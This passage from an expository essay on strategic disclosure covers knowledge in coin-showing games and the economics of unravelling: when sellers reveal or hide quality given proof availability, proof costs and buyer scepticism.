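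Odd then has a reason to abandon the plan. If he has heads and hides it, Even wrongly concludes that he has tails. He still learns her coin, and her false belief is not knowledge, so he wins. But if Even expects him to hide heads as well as tails, she can no longer infer anything from his silence, and the cycle starts again.

The players could solve this by each tossing a second coin in private and showing the first only if the second lands heads. Silence is then equally likely whichever way the first coin landed, so it reveals nothing about it. Each player wins half the time, and neither can do better by changing plans. Using the first coin to decide whether to show it would reveal how it landed.

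We can find the reason for the discrepancy in the definition of knowledge. Van Ditmarsch and Simon evaluate a formula in a situation v after a set of disclosures s:

v, s ⊨ Kᵢα if and only if w, s ⊨ α for every w that player i cannot tell apart from v after s.

The symbol ⊨ means that the formula on its right is true in the situation and after the disclosures on its left. The same s appears on both sides of the definition, so to check whether Even knows Odd's coin in TT, where nobody shows anything, we compare TT with HT and assume that nobody shows anything in HT either. Odd's plan would have had him show his coin in HT, but we ignore this, so Even cannot tell the two situations apart and counts as ignorant. Van Ditmarsch and Simon prove in an appendix that Kwᵢpⱼ is true exactly when player i has seen pⱼ.

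Yet when players compare plans, they do consider what others would do in different situations. To calculate his results, Odd assumes that Even shows her coin in HH and hides it in HT. He relies on her plan when choosing what to do, but ignores it when interpreting what she has done. This is a serious objection to the equilibrium, at least if players know each other's plans.

One could repair the definition by requiring that, after the disclosures in v, a player considers w possible only if the plans prescribe the same disclosures in w. Since everybody sees who shows what to whom, this has the same effect as a public announcement that the players are in a situation where they would make exactly these disclosures. In TT, this amounts to a public announcement that neither coin shows heads.

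The repair complicates a logic that Van Ditmarsch and Simon deliberately keep simple so that they can describe games compactly and compare them with Boolean games. Under the original definition, one can evaluate a goal by knowing the coins and the disclosures, but the added condition also requires knowing what every player would have done in other situations.

### Where the simplification matters

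The two definitions agree if all players follow constant plans, which prescribe the same disclosures however the coins have landed. If player 1 never shows her coin, her silence is as likely with heads as with tails. The advice to hide in "learn and hide" therefore still holds despite the objection. Van Ditmarsch and Simon also prove that if a game whose goals consist of Kw statements has any equilibrium under the maximal rule, it has one with constant plans. In those games, one can look for an equilibrium without considering what players could infer from silence.

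For positive goals, the simplification can only understate players' success, because inference adds knowledge and more knowledge cannot make a positive goal false. In the sharing game, both players want to know both coins. If each shows only heads, they win in HH and lose in the other three situations under the original definition. If they know each other's plans, they win in all four, because a player who shows nothing must have tails.

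Goals that require ignorance are more vulnerable. Suppose the house buyer has the self-positive goal ¬K₂p₁, meaning she wants only that the seller not know that she has room to move. By the original definition, she has two weakly dominant plans. She can never show her coin, or she can show it only if it lands tails, since the seller then learns that she has no room. The plans are equally good under the theory, but only the first keeps her secret if the seller knows which one she follows. Under the second, he will conclude from her silence that she has room.

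The stronger goal ¬Kw₂p₁ avoids this problem because it gives her a reason to hide tails too. The constant plan of hiding is then the only dominant plan.

The objection also affects Ann and Bill in the referee's game, where everybody knows that at least one coin shows heads. Bill's plan to speak only when he has tails, which seemed safe, is risky if Ann knows the plan and never speaks. In HH, she learns from his silence that he has heads, while he learns nothing about her coin. Bill did not want her to learn his coin unless he learned hers, so he loses. With this plan he wins in only one of the three situations, but he would win in two by never speaking. If both players speak only with tails, they still win in all three, because each can infer the other's coin from silence.

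With three players, even a disclosure can reveal something to a person who does not receive it. Suppose player 1 shows her coin to player 2 only if it lands heads. Player 3 cannot see the face, but if he knows her plan and sees her showing player 2 the coin, he can infer that it landed heads. To inform player 2 while keeping player 3 ignorant, player 1 must show player 2 the coin whichever way it lands.

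### Sellers who can prove their quality

So far, we have taken the players' plans as given. Economists have asked when someone who wants to hide bad news will end up with a plan that exposes it. Their standard example is a seller who knows the quality of her goods and can prove it to buyers.

Suppose a seller's goods are worth 1, 2 or 3 to any buyer, with equal probability. She can prove their quality for free or say nothing, but she cannot forge a proof. Buyers know all this and compete with each other, so they pay what they expect the goods to be worth.

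If no seller proved anything, buyers would pay the average quality, 2. A seller with quality 3 could then get 3 by proving it, so she would. Buyers who realise this know that a silent seller has quality 1 or 2, so they pay only 1.5. A seller with quality 2 now gains by proving hers, which leaves only sellers with quality 1 silent.

| Sellers who stay silent | Price for a silent seller | Who gains by proving quality |
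|---|---|---|
| Qualities 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | Quality 3 |
| Qualities 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Quality 2 |
| Quality 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. The standard references are Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

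The same argument works with any number of qualities, even if some are more likely than others. Whenever sellers of different qualities stay silent, buyers pay them all the same price, based on their average quality. The best of them could get more by proving their quality, so they do, and then the next best do the same, until only the worst stay silent. Buyers can work through these steps in their heads before any sale, so the steps need not happen one after another in the market.

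A seller with quality 1 reveals it by staying silent. She would like buyers to consider quality 2 or 3 possible, but they know she would have shown either one. Her plan is the same as showing heads and hiding tails, with heads standing for the two better qualities. The players in the game of Odd and Even could abandon this plan once it started to reveal what they were hiding, but a seller cannot, because with quality 2 or 3 she always does better by showing it.

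### What unravelling requires

Unravelling depends on several conditions. The first is that buyers can verify what sellers disclose. If they couldn't, a seller with quality 1 would claim quality 3. Buyers would ignore such claims and pay everyone 2, so the bad seller would keep her secret and the good seller couldn't stand out. Observation games meet this condition.

Buyers must also know what the seller wants them to believe. Suppose a valuer doesn't know whether an owner wants a high estimate because he is selling his house or a low one because he is paying tax on it. Half the owners are in each position, and the houses are again worth 1, 2 or 3. Sellers prove a value of 3 and hide a value of 1, while taxpayers do the opposite. Everyone with a house worth 2 stays silent. For every silent seller with a house worth 1, there is a silent taxpayer with a house worth 3, so the valuer's best estimate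 for silent owners is 2, and their silence doesn't reveal what each house is worth.

The remaining conditions are that buyers know the seller has proof, that the proof is free, and that buyers are sceptical enough. Relaxing each condition shows what it contributes.

### Sellers who may have no proof

In 1985 Ronald Dye analysed what company managers disclose when investors cannot be sure that a manager has any information. To adapt this idea to our sellers, suppose that half of them have proof of their quality, and that the other half have no proof and cannot show that they lack it.

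Suppose a market has 60 sellers. The 30 without proof of quality have to stay silent, and their goods are worth 2 on average. Of the 30 with proof, 10 have goods of quality 1, 10 of quality 2 and 10 of quality 3. Sellers with quality 2 or 3 show their proof, and those with quality 1 hide it. The 40 silent sellers have goods worth 30 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 70 in total, so buyers pay 1.75 for each. This outcome is stable because a seller with quality 2 still does better by proving it.

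A seller who hides proof of quality 1 therefore gets 0.75 more than her goods are worth. Buyers do not lose by this on average, because the gain comes at the expense of sellers who have no proof to show. The 10 sellers who hide proof gain 7.5 in total, and the 30 who have none lose 0.25 each, which is also 7.5 in total.

The protection shrinks as proof becomes more common.

| Sellers who have proof | Price for a silent seller | Probability that a silent seller has quality 1 |
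|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.75 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.25 | 83% |
| 99% | 1.03 | 98% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

If 99 per cent of sellers have proof, buyers are almost certain that a silent seller has quality 1, but they still count as ignorant in epistemic logic. A seller whose only goal is that buyers not know she has quality 1 achieves it in the first three rows. If she cares about the price, that goal describes her interests well in the first row but badly in the third.

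If sellers without proof could show that they had none, buyers would pay them 2. The remaining silent sellers would all have quality 1, and the unravelling would be complete. Whether sellers can hide a quality of 1 therefore depends on how hard it is for sellers without proof to prove their ignorance.

In observation games, a player can't claim ignorance, because everyone knows she sees her own coins. The pairs of firms that Jansen and Pollak studied are more like Dye's managers, since a firm that stays silent about demand may have learned nothing about it.

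### When proof costs something

A seller may also stay silent because proof is expensive. She may have to pay for a test or reveal details that help her competitors. Robert Verrecchia studied such costs in 1983. In our example, all sellers again have access to proof, but using it now costs c.

If c is 0.25, nothing changes. A seller with quality 2 gets 1.75 after paying for proof, more than the 1.5 she would get if she stayed silent and buyers could not tell whether her quality was 1 or 2.

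If c is 0.75, there are two equilibria. Suppose buyers expect silent sellers to have quality 1 or 2, and so pay them 1.5. A seller with quality 2 would be left with 1.25 after proving it, so she stays silent, and the buyers are right. Now suppose buyers expect all silent sellers to have quality 1, and so pay them 1. The same seller prefers 1.25, so she proves her quality, and the buyers are right again.

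| Cost of proof | Who proves their quality | Price for a silent seller |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Qualities 2 and 3 | 1 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Qualities 2 and 3, or only quality 3 | 1 or 1.5 |
| Between 1 and 1.5 | Only quality 3, or nobody | 1.5 or 2 |
| Above 1.5 | Nobody | 2 |

In the second and third rows, a seller with quality 1 can tell whether her silence will work only if she knows what buyers expect as well as what proof costs. If buyers are suspicious, sellers with better goods pay for proof, which justifies the suspicion.

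### How sceptical people are

Even if proof is free and every seller has it, unravelling requires buyers to ask why a seller is silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in the laboratory with a simple game. A sender has private information and can disclose it to a receiver, who then acts.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, so disclosure did not unravel completely. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they expected or believed. How much senders withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and these expectations were right on average. Receivers also acted largely in line with their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant rather than simply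 failing to act on what they understood.

Credulous buyers can stop the unravelling, as a small example shows. Suppose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and sellers can prove it for free. Sixty per cent of buyers think silence means nothing and pay the overall average of 3. The other 40 per cent work out correctly who stays silent. Each seller meets one buyer at random.

If sellers with quality 1 or 2 stay silent, the sceptical buyers pay them 1.5. A silent seller then gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4 on average. This is more than the 2 that a seller with quality 2 would get by proving her quality, so she prefers to hide it. A seller with quality 3 still gains by proving her quality. Credulous buyers pay silent sellers 3 for goods worth 1.5 on average.

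If only 20 per cent of buyers were credulous, a silent seller would get 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.8. A seller with quality 2 would then prove it, and only a seller with quality 1 would stay silent. She would still get 1.4 on average, so a few credulous buyers are enough to make silence worthwhile for her.

The sellers in this example need to predict buyers' reactions, which the senders in the experiment did well. The results therefore don't support the idea that people hide bad news because they overlook how listeners will react. They hide it partly because many listeners let them. How long this lasts probably depends on whether listeners later discover what they weren't told. A diner may soon find out what a restaurant left off its menu, but someone who buys only one house in her life gets little practice.

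### When saying nothing is enough

If player 2 knows player 1's plan, her silence keeps him from knowing whether p is true only if her plan is to stay silent in at least one situation where p is true and at least one where p is false. Both must be situations he cannot otherwise rule out.

A house buyer can therefore reveal that she could pay more even if she says nothing about her limit. Suppose banks give customers a letter that states the most they can borrow. A buyer who cannot raise her offer would like to show this letter, because it proves that she cannot pay more. If all such buyers have a letter and show it, the seller can conclude that a buyer who shows no letter could raise her offer.

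A silent buyer who has room to pay more is better off if some buyers without room have no letter to show. Suppose 50 of 100 buyers have room, and 25 of the other 50 show a letter. The seller then faces 75 silent buyers, 50 of whom have room. He still doesn't know which ones do, but the probability that a silent buyer has room has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. If that makes him hold out for a higher price, the buyer with room loses money even though he never learned that she had it.

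A person who expects to need silence later can adopt a policy of never commenting, before she knows whether her news will be good or bad. An employer might refuse to discuss any former employee, so that nobody can infer anything about a particular one from a refusal. Such a policy requires silence about good news too. In the first example, a seller who could bind herself to silence before learning her quality would always get 2. With disclosure she would get 1, 2 or 3, which also averages 2. If she dislikes risk, she prefers silence for the same reason that Smith and Jones preferred their employer to keep quiet. But if she then learns that her quality is 3 and nothing binds her, she can gain 1 by breaking her silence. Buyers who know this will not believe she will keep to the policy unless she would lose something by breaking it.
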